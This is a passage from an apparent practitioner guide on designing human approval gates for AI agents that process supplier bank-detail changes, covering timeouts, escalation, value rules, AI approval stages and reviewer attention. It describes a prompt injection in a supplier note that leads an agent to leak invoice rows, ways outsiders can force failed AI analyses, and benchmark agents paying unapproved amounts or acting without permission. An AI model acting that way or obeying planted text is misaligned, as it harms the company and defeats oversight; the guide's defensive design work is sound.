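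This kind of gate is likely to fail in the cases that matter most, because the agent asks for approval only when the model flags something as doubtful. If a well-written email leads the model to classify a fraudulent new account number as genuine, entering it in the supplier's form counts as an ordinary edit, and the agent won't ask for approval. A supervised tool in ServiceNow pauses whenever the agent is about to call it, regardless of how the model classified the email.

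The model's judgment still has some use because it can notice things that nobody wrote a rule for, such as an on-screen message that two suppliers share the same tax number. Rules are also hard to apply to computer use, where the agent changes a phone number and a bank account in the same way, by typing into a form and clicking "Save". Pausing on every use of the tool would stop the agent for both. Changes to bank details are better moved from computer use to a separate tool that always pauses.

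If the rules produce forty requests a day, the reviewer will start approving them without reading them. The remedy is to narrow the supervised tool so that it pauses for new account numbers rather than for every edit to a supplier's record.

Makers can also mistake a written instruction for an enforced rule. The instructions for the sample agent in ServiceNow's developer guide include "NEVER modify without user approval", but the agent can only look up incidents and search the web, so it cannot modify anything anyway. If a maker copied the sample and added an autonomous tool for changing supplier records, that sentence would be the only safeguard against the agent changing the bank details in response to the Friday email.

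## What happens when the reviewer does not answer

If the accountant named as reviewer for the supplier's new bank details has gone home, is on leave or overlooks the message, what happens next depends on the gate. Some gates drop the action, some let it through, and some keep waiting.

The table shows what each gate does when nobody answers. "Not documented" means the vendor's description of the gate doesn't cover this case. "Not established" means Salesforce may well publish a limit, but a company has to find and test it before relying on it.

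| Gate | Longest wait | Default outcome | Who learns of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval in a Power Automate flow | 30 days from the start of the run; approvals reportedly expire after 28 to 29.5 | The run times out and the action after the approval doesn't happen (fail closed) | The maker, by a failure email that can be hard to trace |
| Multistage approval or request for information in Copilot Studio | 30 days, the limit on the flow | Not documented for the request itself | Not documented |
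| Computer use supervision in Copilot Studio (preview) | Until the time given in the request email; usual length not documented | The run stops | The reviewer sees the deadline beforehand; later notice not documented |
| ServiceNow "Ask for Approval" without a due date | No limit given | The flow keeps waiting | Not documented |
| ServiceNow "Ask for Approval" with a due date | Until the due date | Approve, reject or cancel, as the builder chose | Not documented |
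| ServiceNow supervised agent | Not documented | The flow stays paused; what becomes of the agent's run is not documented | The reviewer gets the question; notice of expiry not documented |
| Salesforce approval step | Not established | Not established | Not established |

### When a Power Automate run reaches its limit

A run in Power Automate can last at most 30 days. In *Power Automate’s 30-Day Run Limit*, Jones (2026) quotes Microsoft's list of limits and writes that the clock starts with the run and keeps going while an approval is pending. After 30 days, every pending step times out. A second approval stage doesn't restart the clock, so if the first reviewer takes 20 days, the second has only 10. In *Stop Copilot Auto-Approvals with a Human-in-the-Loop Flow*, Bertram (2026) writes that pauses in Copilot Studio have the same limit, which fits the 30 days Microsoft gives for agent flows.

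The approval seems to expire a little before the run does. A Microsoft support page gives 28 days as the timeout for approvals, but then gives 29.5 days as the enforced limit and 30 days as the point when the run fails. Arshad (2026), in *Long run automate flow*, saw leave requests expire after 29 days. A company that needs an answer should plan to get it in fewer than 28 days.

Suppose the accountant starts four weeks' leave on Friday at 17:00 without having seen the 16:40 request. If the approval step expires after 29.5 days, it does so at 4:40 on a Sunday morning. When she returns on Monday at 9:00, the request may still be waiting for her, because the approval request is a separate record in Dataverse and doesn't expire with the run, as Collab365's *Overcoming Power Automate 30 day limits* explains. If she clicks "Approve", no run is left to receive her answer. The supplier's account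 number stays as it was, though she has every reason to think she has dealt with the request.

The maker may not notice either. Power Automate keeps a run's history for about 30 days, so the failed run drops out of the list at about the time it fails. Collab365's *Power Automate* (2026) describes makers who get a failure email, find no failed run and assume the email is a false alarm. Its figures for how long the history lasts differ from Microsoft's, but one would expect this symptom if unanswered runs fail after about 30 days and their history is kept for about as long.

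### A shorter timeout with its own branch

The maker can avoid all this by setting a shorter timeout on the approval action. Bertram uses values such as P3D, the standard notation for three days. The maker then adds a second branch after the approval, opens its "Configure run after" setting, ticks "has timed out" and clears "is successful". The flow takes this branch only if nobody answered in time, and the branch can mark the request as expired, write to a log and tell an employee.

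The flow's maker has to set their own timeout. In a forum discussion, lukasa3 doubted that a "has timed out" branch would still run once the platform's 30-day limit had ended the flow. By Microsoft's figures, the approval expires at most half a day before the run ends, so the branch would have no more time than that. Nobody in the discussion reported testing this.

P3D means 72 hours, including weekends. Friday's request would expire on Monday at 16:40, so the accountant would have most of Monday to answer it. With P2D, it would expire on Sunday at 16:40, and any request left unanswered on a Friday afternoon would fail before anyone came back to work.

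If a maker also ticks "has timed out" on the payment step, perhaps to clear an error during testing, that step can start without an answer. A condition between the approval and the payment that accepts only "Approve" would still block the payment. Jones advises testing the timeout with a short value, because otherwise a maker whose timeout branch does nothing won't find out for 30 days.

Computer use supervision already has a timeout, and according to Microsoft the email to the reviewer gives the date and time when the request expires. If that time falls on Saturday, the accountant's reply on Monday comes too late. Microsoft doesn't say how long the wait usually is or in what state the agent leaves the form it was filling in. A half-completed supplier form is harmless if nobody saved it, but some websites save each page as the agent moves to the next. The maker should let one request expire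 on a test system and then check the form.

### Storing the request outside the run

Some decisions may properly take longer than 30 days, for example when the company wants a signed letter from the supplier's new bank. Jones describes Microsoft's documented method for these, which uses two flows and keeps the request in Dataverse between them. For the supplier's change of bank details it would work as follows:

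1. The first flow creates the approval with an action that returns an ID and doesn't wait. It stores the ID on a change request together with both account numbers, and ends.
2. The approval remains in Dataverse until the reviewer answers.
3. The answer changes the status of the approval, and the change starts the second flow. This flow finds the change request with the matching ID and carries out the decision.

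No run is open between the first step and the third, so the wait can last longer than the 30-day limit. In *Extend A Power Automate Approval Over The 30 Day Limit*, Devaney builds the pair of flows for a manufacturer whose managers request money for equipment. According to his replies to readers, only the account that owns the flows needs a premium license. The method also needs Dataverse, which Arshad's company didn't have.

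In Bertram's version, the second flow picks up the stored ID with a "Wait for an approval" action. That flow would have its own 30-day limit, so starting it at the same time as the first would gain little. Devaney's second flow starts when the answer arrives, so it doesn't have to wait.

The second flow depends on matching a few values exactly. Devaney's version starts only if the source of the approval is "Budget Request", but at one point he tells the maker to store "Budget Requests". If a maker copied both, no answer would start the flow, and to the reviewer this would look exactly like a successful approval. The flow also recognizes a completed approval by a numeric code, 192350004. Jones advises against copying such codes from old articles because they can change and the next maintainer can't tell what they mean.

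A commenter under Devaney's article pointed out that an approval can also end up canceled, abandoned, expired or suspended. Devaney's second flow doesn't respond to any of these outcomes, so if someone canceled the approval for a budget request, the request would keep the status "Submitted". Another commenter wrote that all pending approvals were canceling automatically and asked why. In a two-flow design, such cancellations could continue for weeks without producing an error.

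The design also changes what a late answer does. An approval on day 31 has no effect with a single flow, but with two flows even an approval on day 90 starts the second flow and changes the supplier's bank account, whether or not anyone else remembers the request. The company therefore has to set its own deadline. Jones suggests storing a due date, a status and the time of the next reminder with each request. A scheduled flow would send reminders about overdue requests and mark the oldest ones as expired, and the second flow would check the status before acting. Jones notes that Microsoft documents the limit and the two flows, while the reminders and checks are Collab365's own advice.

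### ServiceNow's due dates and idle conversations

ServiceNow's flows have a separate approval action with a due date. ServiceNow's *Ask for Approval action* (2026) explains that when the date passes, the action can approve, reject or cancel the request, as the builder chose. Without a due date, the flow may wait forever. ServiceNow also recommends adding a rejection rule with a time limit in case nobody approves. If the builder defines only an approval rule and it isn't met, the result is "canceled", so the flow has to handle that value too.

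In ServiceNow's example, the action fails open. When someone creates or updates a high-priority incident, the flow asks the assigned technician's manager whether the assignment is suitable. It waits one business day (8:00 to 17:00 on weekdays), then approves the request automatically so that the repair isn't held up. This is sensible for an outage because delay causes most of the harm and someone can change the assignment later.

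If a builder copied the example for the supplier's bank details, the request from Friday at 16:40 would use 20 minutes of the schedule on Friday and the remaining 8 hours and 40 minutes on Monday. The new account number would go into the record on Monday at 16:40 without anyone having looked at it. The builder should choose "reject" for this request.

Due dates also need testing. In the forum thread *Time out using ASK for Approval Due date*, a user reported that approvals with a two-minute limit were still marked "Requested" after the limit had passed. Approving and rejecting by hand worked. This is one person's report and the cause isn't clear, but the two-minute limit makes the test quick to repeat.

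It is harder to determine what finally happens to the supervised agent. ServiceNow gives no maximum wait for a flow that pauses for its support user, but the conversation in the Now Assist panel does time out. ServiceNow's *AI Agents FAQ & Troubleshooting* (2025) gives the panel's limit as two hours and names the settings that control it. According to ServiceNow's *Closing Virtual Agent and Agent Chat conversations*, an hourly job closes conversations that have been idle for longer than the limit, which is two hours by default. If the job counts the conversation as idle from Friday at 16:40, when the agent asked its question, it would close the conversation between 18:40 and 19:40 that evening.

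ServiceNow doesn't say what happens to a run when the reviewer doesn't answer, and users' reports differ. *Virtual agent conversation does not stop* describes a run that was still "in progress" after someone ended its conversation by hand. In *How Do You Abort/Stop a Running AI Agent*, SN Arch Guy (2025) lists three runs, one of which canceled itself after an unstated time. A timer may end some runs, but the reports don't show whether it applies to a run waiting for approval.

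The supplier would be worst off if the conversation closed while the run stayed open. The accountant would have no question to answer on Monday, and the open run might keep the agent from starting again on the same record, as in the log that YashKumarV posted. Even a successful run might block the agent, because its conversation stays open by default after the run has finished, according to ServiceNow's *Follow-up conversations* (2026). A supplier who wrote twice in the same thread would then get a response only to the first email. ServiceNow doesn't say whether a finished run's conversation blocks a new trigger, so the builder should test whether a second email on the same record starts the agent.

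An administrator could raise the idle limit to cover a weekend, which would take 231,600 seconds from Friday at 16:40 to Monday at 9:00. The FAQ mentions two settings, one for the panel's own channel and one for all ServiceNow chats. Changing the second would also leave other employees' abandoned chats open for days. It is simpler to keep the payment decision out of the chat window. The agent can file a change request, and a flow with an "Ask for Approval" action and a due date can wait for the answer.

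If a run fails, ServiceNow shows a message in the Now Assist panel or in Virtual Agent, its chatbot, according to ServiceNow's *Now Assist AI agents capabilities*. The message reaches someone who has the panel open, but it isn't much help when the run failed because the only person who would see it was away.

For Salesforce's approval steps, a company has to find out how long a request can stay open and what the process does when the time is up. Leaving a test request unanswered for two weeks can show only that any limit is longer than two weeks. Meanwhile, the builder can store a deadline in the change request, have a scheduled flow close requests that have passed it, and have the step that edits the supplier's record first check that the request is still open. This should work as long as the deadline is shorter than Salesforce's own limit.

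### How many requests pile up

The length of the timeout also affects how many requests are open at a time. By Little's law, from queueing theory, the average number of pending requests equals the number that arrive each day multiplied by the average number of days each one waits.

Suppose the company's suppliers trigger 20 requests a day. Reviewers answer 18 of them after half a day on average and never answer the other 2. On average, 18 × 0.5 = 9 of the requests that will be answered are pending at any time. If the only limit is the platform's 30 days, another 2 × 30 = 60 unanswered requests are also pending, for a total of 69. A two-day limit reduces the 60 to 2 × 2 = 4 and the total to 13, assuming reviewers answer all of the other 18 within two days.

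Under the 30-day limit, nobody will ever answer 60 of the 69 requests on the list. A reviewer has to pick out the 9 live requests and is likely to miss some, so the number of unanswered requests would probably rise further. A two-week trial would not show the full problem, because the list would hold only 37 requests by then. With two flows and no deadline, the list would never stop growing and would hold 209 requests after 100 days.

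With a shorter limit, 2 requests a day expire unanswered, and somebody has to pick them up. That is better than 60 requests that nobody sees, but only if the timeout branch notifies somebody.

On a Power Automate forum, one maker worried that ignored approvals would fill up a flow that asked buyers each day to approve purchase orders. The flow's concurrency setting (the number of things it may do at the same time) was at the maximum of 50, so the maker expected five ignored requests a day to fill it in ten days. The accepted answer was a five-day timeout, which would keep the ignored requests to about 25. The maker did not report that the flow had actually filled up. The setting applied to a loop within a single run, so requests from different days would probably not have shared the 50 places.

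A limit across runs exists only if the maker sets one on the trigger. By default, a trigger starts as many runs as possible at once, according to Microsoft's *Optimize Power Automate triggers*, so 50 is not a general limit on pending approvals. If the maker turns on concurrency control, each waiting approval takes up one place. Another forum user had the limit at 1, so each request waited until someone answered the previous one. Raising it to 20 solved the problem. With a cap of 50 and no timeout, the invoice flow would be full after about three weeks, holding 9 live requests and 41 that nobody was going to answer. The supplier's next email would then have to wait for a place.

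Too many waiting runs can also cause the flow to refuse new events. Muniraju (2023) had concurrency control on and got an error from a form when 11 runs were waiting. A maker should find out whether a supplier's email would be tried again after such a refusal. Concurrency control is also hard to turn off in some flows with SharePoint triggers. Microsoft lists an error that appears when a maker tries, and the workaround is to export the flow and edit its file, so it is better to try the setting on a copy first.

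### Reviewers who are away together

Adding reviewers can make a request more or less likely to fail for lack of an answer, depending on how their answers are combined. Suppose the company assigns three accountants, and each is independently absent on a given day with a probability of 0.2. If the first response decides, the request fails that day only if all three are absent, which has a probability of 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.008, or 0.8%. If all three must approve, the request fails if any of them is absent, which has a probability of 1 − 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.488, or 48.8%.

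Both figures assume that the accountants' absences are independent. In practice, people are often away at the same time because of holidays, school vacations, a flu outbreak in the office or a company outing. For example, suppose that one working day in ten falls in a holiday period, and that each accountant is absent with a probability of 0.65 on those days and 0.15 on the others. The average is still 0.2, but all three are away 27.5% of the time in holiday periods and 0.3% of the time otherwise. That gives 3.1% overall, nearly four times the first estimate. The failure rate of "everyone must approve" falls slightly because the absences overlap more, but it is still 44.3%.

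In a fraud, the rate that matters is also the one for the day the fraudster chooses to write, not the overall rate. A supplier's genuine change of bank can come on any day, but a fraudster may well pick the Friday before a public holiday. The company should work out its cover for that day and name someone who isn't taking it off. Two people whose leave doesn't coincide are more useful than three from the same small team.

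By default, ServiceNow's "Ask for Approval" action also creates requests for inactive users and groups, so that a flow keeps working when an approver's account is later deactivated. If one of the three accountants leaves the company and all users must approve, she can no longer do so, and the request fails every time until someone changes the list. If the rule is "Anyone approves", the other two can still approve, so nobody would notice her absence at least until both are on leave. A system property stops the action from creating requests for inactive users and groups.

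### Four ways to treat silence

Suppose nobody has answered the supplier's request from Friday at 16:40 when its three-day timeout ends on Monday at 16:40. The flow can then do one of four things.

If the reviewer does not answer a request to change a supplier's account number, the workflow can fail closed, which keeps the old number in place and leaves an honest supplier unpaid. Nobody is then working on the request unless the timeout branch has told an employee. An expired request should therefore look different from a rejected one, because nobody has reviewed the new account yet. Jones recommends a visible "Expired" status and a way for the process owner to restart the request.

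If the reviewer does not answer, the system can fail open and accept the new account. This can cost less than failing closed if fraud is rare and the company loses only one payment. Suppose one unanswered request in 500 is fraudulent, the invoice is for $18,400, and a late payment costs $100 in fees and staff time. Failing open then loses $18,400 ÷ 500, or about $37 per request, while failing closed costs about $100. But the changed record diverts later payments too, and if it takes three monthly invoices to discover the fraud, the expected loss is about $110 per request. Fraud may also become more common, because anyone who learns that unanswered requests are accepted does best to send them when nobody will answer. Three fraudulent requests in 500 would make failing open more expensive even for a single invoice.

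Bertram allows low-risk requests to be resolved automatically when the outcome is acceptable and the company has documented it. Acknowledging an email might qualify. He also warns against letting a model's confidence score bypass human review of requests involving money or access. A timer is an even weaker reason to bypass review, because its expiry gives no information about the request.

The third option is to escalate the request to a second reviewer, such as the finance manager. For a purchase approval, Jones gives the example of a reminder after two business days, an escalation after four and an expiry after seven. For Friday's request, that would mean a reminder on Tuesday, an escalation to the finance manager on Thursday and an expiry the following Tuesday, all at 16:40. If the invoice is due on Wednesday, the company needs a quicker schedule, such as a reminder on Monday at 10:00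 and an escalation at noon. P-style durations count nights and weekends, so the flow has to calculate these times from a calendar.

After escalation, two approval requests are open, because the accountant's original stays in her list. If she returns and approves it while the finance manager is rejecting the second one, the company has two conflicting answers. In a single flow, her approval has no effect because the first request has already timed out, but in a two-flow design both answers would start the second flow. The change request should store only the ID of the current approval, and the flow should ignore answers to any other. The flow should also cancel the old request where the platform allows it, so that the accountant doesn't spend time on it.

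A second reviewer who knows less about the supplier may approve just because the request is late and someone is complaining. The escalated request should include the phone number on file and a note that nobody has checked the new account yet. A reader of Devaney's article raised the related case of a payroll team that needs to reassign expense claims when an approver is unexpectedly absent. If reassignment is possible, the company has to decide who may do it, since anyone who can choose the reviewer can choose a lenient one.

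Finally, the flow can carry out the steps that would be right whatever the reviewer decides. It leaves the change request open and sends the supplier a fixed reply saying that the company will phone. If the company's rules already allow payments to known accounts without review, it can also pay the $18,400 to the account on file. A genuine supplier that has opened a new account but not yet closed the old one then gets its money on time, which neither of the first two options achieves safely. The worst likely result is a returned payment.

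Freezing all payments to the supplier until someone has checked the request also protects against fraud, but it lets any outsider stop those payments by sending a false email. Any freeze should have its own deadline and a named person who can lift it. For bank details, the company should therefore start with the safe partial action, escalate the open request on Monday, and let it expire unapproved if the second reviewer doesn't answer either.

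### Approving Friday's facts on Monday

An answer can arrive within the time limit and still be based on outdated information. The request the accountant opens on Monday shows Friday's records, with the account number on file, the new number, and an unpaid invoice for $18,400. At 8:15 on Monday, the supplier calls about the payment, and a colleague in treasury pays the invoice by hand to the old account. At 9:10 the accountant calls the supplier, confirms that it has changed banks, and approves the request. The flow updates the bank details and then pays the invoice a second time.

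She was right about the account, but the payment part of her approval had been out of date for 55 minutes, and she could not have known this from the request. The flow should therefore read the finance system again after the approval and before each step that changes something. If someone has already paid the invoice, the flow should skip the payment. If the account on file differs from the one she saw, it should stop and send a new request with the current numbers.

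Jones's list of checks includes the current stage of the process and a version number, which should match the one the run read earlier. If the version number counts every edit to the supplier's record, even a clerk's correction to the supplier's street address on Monday morning would make the company ask for approval again. Comparing only the fields the reviewer saw is more practical, but these have to include everything that would have changed her mind. The flow should therefore also compare the invoice amount, in case the supplier has issued a credit note.

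Some changes never reach the finance system. For example, the supplier may have written to all its customers on Sunday to say that someone had broken into its mailbox. The flow can check whether the same sender or the supplier's domain has sent anything since Friday at 16:40, and show those messages next to the request. It can't interpret them, and the phone call remains the better check. If she called on Friday but is only approving the request on Monday, she should call again first.

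An agent using one of ServiceNow's supervised tools fills in the tool's inputs before it pauses for approval, and ServiceNow doesn't say whether the agent looks at the record again afterward. The builder can put that check into the tool. For a change of account number, the tool can take the old number as an extra input along with the new one, and make the change only if the old number still matches the record.

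## Gates that decide without a person

A fixed rule or a language model can decide on the supplier's request at 16:41 on Friday, when no reviewer is at a desk, but both let some bad requests through. The company can also have the agent take an action that somebody can still undo, such as scheduling a payment that the bank won't send until Tuesday.

### Rules that compare values

A rule is a comparison that a workflow makes the same way every time. In Microsoft's expense example, the rule sends claims above $5,000 to a manager. The wording of an email cannot change the result, as long as the workflow takes its numbers from the finance system and not from the agent's summary.

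For the supplier mailbox, the company might set these rules:

| Rule | Setting | What gets past it |
|---|---|---|
| Account match | Any account number that differs from the one on file goes to a reviewer | A fraudulent number already on file |
| Invoice match | Pay only if supplier and amount agree with an open purchase order | An order that was itself wrong |
| Amount | An invoice above $5,000 goes to a manager | Small invoices, including a large one split up |
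| Running total | More than $5,000 per supplier in 30 days goes to a manager | Invoices spaced far apart, or spread over several suppliers |
| Allowed recipients | Replies go only to addresses on file | An intruder in the supplier's real mailbox |
| Hourly limit | After 10 payments in an hour, stop and alert an employee | A single wrong payment |

When a rule refers an action to a manager, the action still has to wait for a person. The $18,400 invoice is above the limit, so a request sent on Friday may sit unanswered until Monday. The rules save time on the other requests in the mailbox. If 17 of the day's 20 requests are small invoices for accounts on file, only three need a person.

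The hourly limit protects against repeated faults, such as an agent paying the same list again and again. An outsider can also use the limit to stop the agent by sending enough emails to use up the allowance, so the alert has to reach somebody who can restart it.

Lists of allowed recipients reject some legitimate requests. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026) reports that its checks raised false alarms in 22 runs of simulated tasks. In 15 of them, the user had authorized the recipient only in free text, which the list doesn't use. In one of those 15, the system also correctly flagged a payment to "UNKNOWN_IBAN", a placeholder for an account number. For the supplier mailbox, the company wants a list that ignores free text, because an outsider wrote the text.

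A payment gate has to check the exact amount as well as the payee. In *Bank-World* (2026), a benchmark of agents on banking tasks, an agent using the model Opus paid two suppliers $19,200 and $13,600 in 5 of 8 attempts, when it had authority only for installments of $6,720 and $4,760. The suppliers were the right ones, so a list of approved recipients would have let both payments through. On nine other tasks that required approval first, three of the four models each paid without approval, or paid the wrong amount, in 11 to 17 of the 61 to 64 attempts in which they acted. The fourth model, Grok, did so in none of 67. A payment step that compares the amount with the approved one would stop such errors whichever model the agent uses.

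Rules also go out of date. *TRACE* (2026) describes a $45,000 invoice that matches its purchase order. Under the agent's written procedure, only invoices of $50,000 or more go to the procurement department, but the company has since lowered the limit to $25,000. The supplier's record also has a flag requiring procurement review, but the procedure doesn't include checking that flag, so the agent continues without the review. The flow should read the current limit from where the finance department maintains it, because people may forget to update a copy in the agent's instructions.

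### An invoice split into four

Suppose the supplier sends four invoices for $4,600 each instead of one for $18,400. All four are below $5,000, and if the account number is the one on file, the amount rule passes them all. The supplier may have done this because it made four deliveries, or to keep a manager from seeing an inflated bill.

The running total catches the split at the second invoice, when the supplier's total reaches $9,200. The first $4,600 has already been paid by then, so the rule limits unreviewed payments but doesn't eliminate them. A supplier could still send a $4,900 invoice every 31 days and collect $58,800 in a year without a manager seeing any of the invoices. Adding a yearly limit would help, as would a monthly list of suppliers whose invoices fall just below the threshold.

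According to Microsoft, the left side of a condition in Copilot Studio accepts only an input of the approval. The flow therefore has to add up the supplier's invoices first and pass in the total as a number. The total should include invoices that the flow has accepted but not yet paid. Otherwise, if four emails arrived in the same minute, the total would be zero for each. Even with those invoices included, two runs can both read the total before either has added to it. The maker can avoid this by letting only one run do the check at a time.

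The agent shouldn't add up a supplier's invoices itself. *DEPUTYBENCH* (Zhao and Lin, 2026) tested models on simulated company tasks in which permission depended on records the agent had to look up. In 27 matched tasks, six models took the restricted action in 3.5% of runs when the records showed that they had no permission, and in 10.3% when the deciding records were missing. The gap was widest in a privacy task that depended on a cumulative cross-border total, where the models took the action in 2 of 18 runs when the records showed no permission and in 26 of 36 when the records were incomplete. Zhao and Lin picked out that task after seeing the results, and without it and three similar tasks the gap nearly disappeared. Still, an agent that can't find all of a supplier's invoices seems likely to treat the ones it found as the complete set, whereas a flow can stop when the query fails.

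Some harmful sequences of actions involve no amounts that a gate could add up. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who lets an agent send an auditor only summary totals. Text planted in a supplier's note leads the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file and ask to send it. The tool and the recipient are both allowed, so only the file's history shows the problem. The paper proposes a monitor that records which data each file came from. The monitor detected 89.2% of 120 violations, and when it also blocked the action, harmful effects fell from 43.3% to 5.0% for one agent. None of the three platforms documents a check like this for its approvals, so the invoice agent should not have both access to other suppliers' data and a reply tool that accepts free text.

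### AI approval stages in Copilot Studio

Some approvals require reading a contract or judging whether a description of goods fits an order, which rules can't do. For these, a maker can add an AI stage to a multistage approval in Copilot Studio, where manual stages go to people. The maker writes criteria, attaches documents, images, text or company knowledge, and chooses a model. The model returns an approval or a rejection with reasons. Microsoft promotes the stage for invoices, purchase orders and new suppliers, and says it decides in seconds, even outside business hours.

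Microsoft advises makers to list either reasons to approve or reasons to reject, because mixing them can confuse the model, and to say what should happen when information is missing. For invoices, the maker might write "Reject if the purchase order number is missing or the total differs from the order total." The model may not have today's date, so a criterion about overdue invoices needs the date as an input. The flow should still compare the two account numbers, which it can do without error, and pass the result to the approval as a yes/no input.

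Models look useful for checking documents but not reliable enough to work alone. In *LLM-Based Policy Compliance Verification of Loan Applications* (2026), a model found 11 of 13 known exceptions to a lender's policy in 11 applications. It also found some that people had missed and raised false alarms. In one of its two misses, the model recognized the exception but marked the rule as met because the application had already disclosed the exception. A fraudster who openly explains why the bank details have changed might benefit from the same leniency. *Leveraging LLMs to Streamline the Review of Public Funding Applications* (2025) covers about 7,000 checks of fields in 200 applications, and on average 76% of the checks needed no manual review. That figure includes errors that an evaluator could recognize at a glance, so it assumes an evaluator sees the results.

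The supplier's bank details are a different problem because nothing in the email or the company's records shows whether the change is genuine. An accountant finds out by phoning the number on file, but the model can't phone anyone or ask a question. A more capable model would lack the same information, so its "Approve" would mean only that the email looks normal, and a competent fraudster's email looks normal too.

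Microsoft's advice on using AI Approvals for financial decisions is inconsistent. Its *FAQ for AI Approvals* lists invoice processing and supplier onboarding among the intended uses, but also warns that the feature wasn't designed for high-stakes decisions that affect finances or legal status. A cautious reading is that the AI stage may check whether an invoice is complete and matches its order, while a person decides where the money goes. Microsoft also warns that documents can contain hidden instructions that override the maker's. The stage includes protection against such attacks, but a supplier's PDF comes from outside the company, and Microsoft publishes no figure for how often the protection fails.

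The routing after the AI stage determines which decisions a person sees. In Inogic's *Multi-Stage AI Invoice Approval in Dynamics 365 Using Copilot Agents* (2026), a walkthrough by a Microsoft partner, an invoice that the model approves receives final approval, and one it rejects goes to a manager. The manager can therefore correct a wrong rejection but never sees a wrong approval. For the supplier's bank details, the maker should send both approvals and rejections to the reviewer and use the model only to list anything odd.

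itelio's copy of a Microsoft notice gave October 28, 2025 as the date of general availability for AI stages, and an update to the notice postponed it without a new date.

### When the model reaches no decision

The AI stage has a third result, "Analysis failed", for when the model can't produce a decision. Microsoft's example is a $400 claim under instructions to approve expenses under $500 and reject those over $300. Too little information or a blurred, corrupted or password-protected file can also cause a failure.

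Microsoft says a failed analysis moves the request to the next stage by default, as an approval does. This is sensible if the next stage is manual, because a person can then judge the request. But Microsoft doesn't say what happens if the analysis fails in the last stage. An approval there ends the whole process as approved, so if a failure is handled the same way, a request that the model couldn't judge would count as approved. It might instead end as rejected or with an error. Inogic's *Automating Training Request Approvals Using AI in Microsoft Copilot Studio* (2026) builds its approval around an AI decision and tells makers to check the output carefully before updating records, but it doesn't answer this question either.

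Microsoft's own expense process has a similar gap. The $5,000 condition comes right after the AI stage, and Microsoft doesn't say what happens when the analysis fails. If the process moves on to that condition, the $400 claim that the model couldn't judge would be approved because it is small. If the process skips to the manager's stage, a person sees the claim. The difference matters because an outsider can cause a failure on purpose by sending a password-protected invoice.

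The maker can test this in a few minutes by giving the stage the contradictory instructions from Microsoft's example and a $400 claim, first with a condition after the stage and then with nothing after it. Whatever the result, placing a manual stage directly after every AI stage is safer.

An AI stage also consumes Copilot Credits, the units in which Microsoft charges for such work, and the approval stops if the environment has too few. Microsoft doesn't say whether it resumes once somebody adds credits, or whether anyone is notified. A busy chat agent in the same environment could perhaps use up the credits, and an approval meant to run without a person would then have to wait for an administrator.

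### Drafts, held payments and delays

Making the action reversible also removes the need for an immediate decision. The agent can file a change request instead of making the change, or save a reply as a draft. A draft never takes effect by itself, so if nobody looks at it, the gate fails closed.

*Shall We Approve?* (2026) describes a software development system that runs an agent's commands where they can be reversed and rolls back any command the approver blocks. The approver can therefore judge what a command did. A finance system could do something similar by preparing Friday's payments as a batch and showing the resulting balances before the bank makes any of them.

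A company can also easily overestimate what it can undo. *Can You Undo It?* (2026), a study of classifying agents' actions by reversibility, cautions that the classifications can become outdated when tools change and don't reliably cover hidden downstream automation. An edit to the supplier's record is reversible until the nightly payment program reads the new account number. If that program runs at 20:00, the company has 3 hours and 20 minutes to undo the Friday edit, most of it after office hours.

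To hold a payment, the agent schedules the $18,400 for a later date, and anyone in the finance department may cancel it before then. The company should make it easy to cancel a payment and harder to release one early, because a mistaken cancellation only makes the payment late.

A hold fails open if it releases the payment when nobody objects, so that silence counts as approval. If an employee reviews half of the held payments and catches half of the bad ones among them, the hold stops a quarter of the bad payments and releases the rest. A 48-hour hold that starts at 16:40 on a Friday would be weaker still, because it includes only 20 minutes of office time.

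The company can make it more likely that someone sees a held payment before its release by counting only working hours toward the hold and having a named employee open the list of held payments each morning. To make the hold fail closed, the flow can release a payment only after that employee has marked it as seen, but this is an approval again, and the payment will wait if she is on leave.

A supplier can help check a change to its bank details. The company notifies the contacts it already had that the account will change in five working days unless the supplier objects. A real supplier who never asked for the change has a strong reason to respond. The notice shouldn't go only to the email address on file, because an intruder in the mailbox could delete it. A text message or a letter is better, though a letter may need more than five days. This is a useful second check, but accepting the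 new account whenever the supplier is silent is again a choice to fail open.

### How carefully people review requests

Whether a rule or a model should replace a human reviewer depends partly on how good the reviewer is. Recent measurements of human reviewers are discouraging, although nearly all come from programming or simulated errands.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its programming agent approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans the agent presents. Most prompts are probably for harmless commands, so the approval rate alone doesn't prove carelessness. Anthropic therefore hired 1,053 testers and replaced one prompt in each session with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. The testers blocked it in 143 cases, or 13.6%. They blocked about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The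 testers were not working on their own projects and had nothing at stake, and Anthropic published the figures to explain why it was reducing the number of prompts.

Hossain and colleagues ran a study closer to office work. Eighty unpaid volunteers each judged 12 requests from an agent dealing with email, documents and purchasing, half of them unsafe. How many unsafe requests they approved depended heavily on what the request showed:

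| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Details, the user's original limits and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, with the combined effect stated in one sentence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

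The difference between the last two rows could be due to chance. The improvement from the first row is much larger, and it supports putting the account numbers, the email and the company's rule into the accountant's request. Even with all of these details, the reviewers approved about a quarter to a third of the unsafe requests.

Having a model select the doubtful cases doesn't solve this either. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people outside the software industry supervise a simulated assistant through 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the task, such as buying a $25 lounge pass. People who decided on every action approved 40% of those seven and spent 142 seconds in total, about 8 seconds per action. In a second group, a model allowed eight actions and sent the other ten to the person, including all seven that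 went beyond the task. People approved 46% of the seven. A third group first set its own rules, choosing "ask" for 114 of 140, and then approved 67% of the actions beyond the task that they were asked about. The groups were asked about different sets of actions, so the 67% isn't strictly comparable with the other rates.

Some people switch off approval prompts when they are frequent. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) covers 290 reports of problems involving agents and users' files. User review contributed to 105 of them, and in 80 the user had set the agent to run everything without asking.

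Even attentive people find some requests hard to judge. In *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026), three people separately judged whether 106 changes proposed by office agents were authorized. They answered "unsure" in 75 of 318 ratings, and 28 of the changes had no clear majority for yes or no. A company's uncertain cases may well be the ones where its rules are unclear, and a second reviewer won't settle those.

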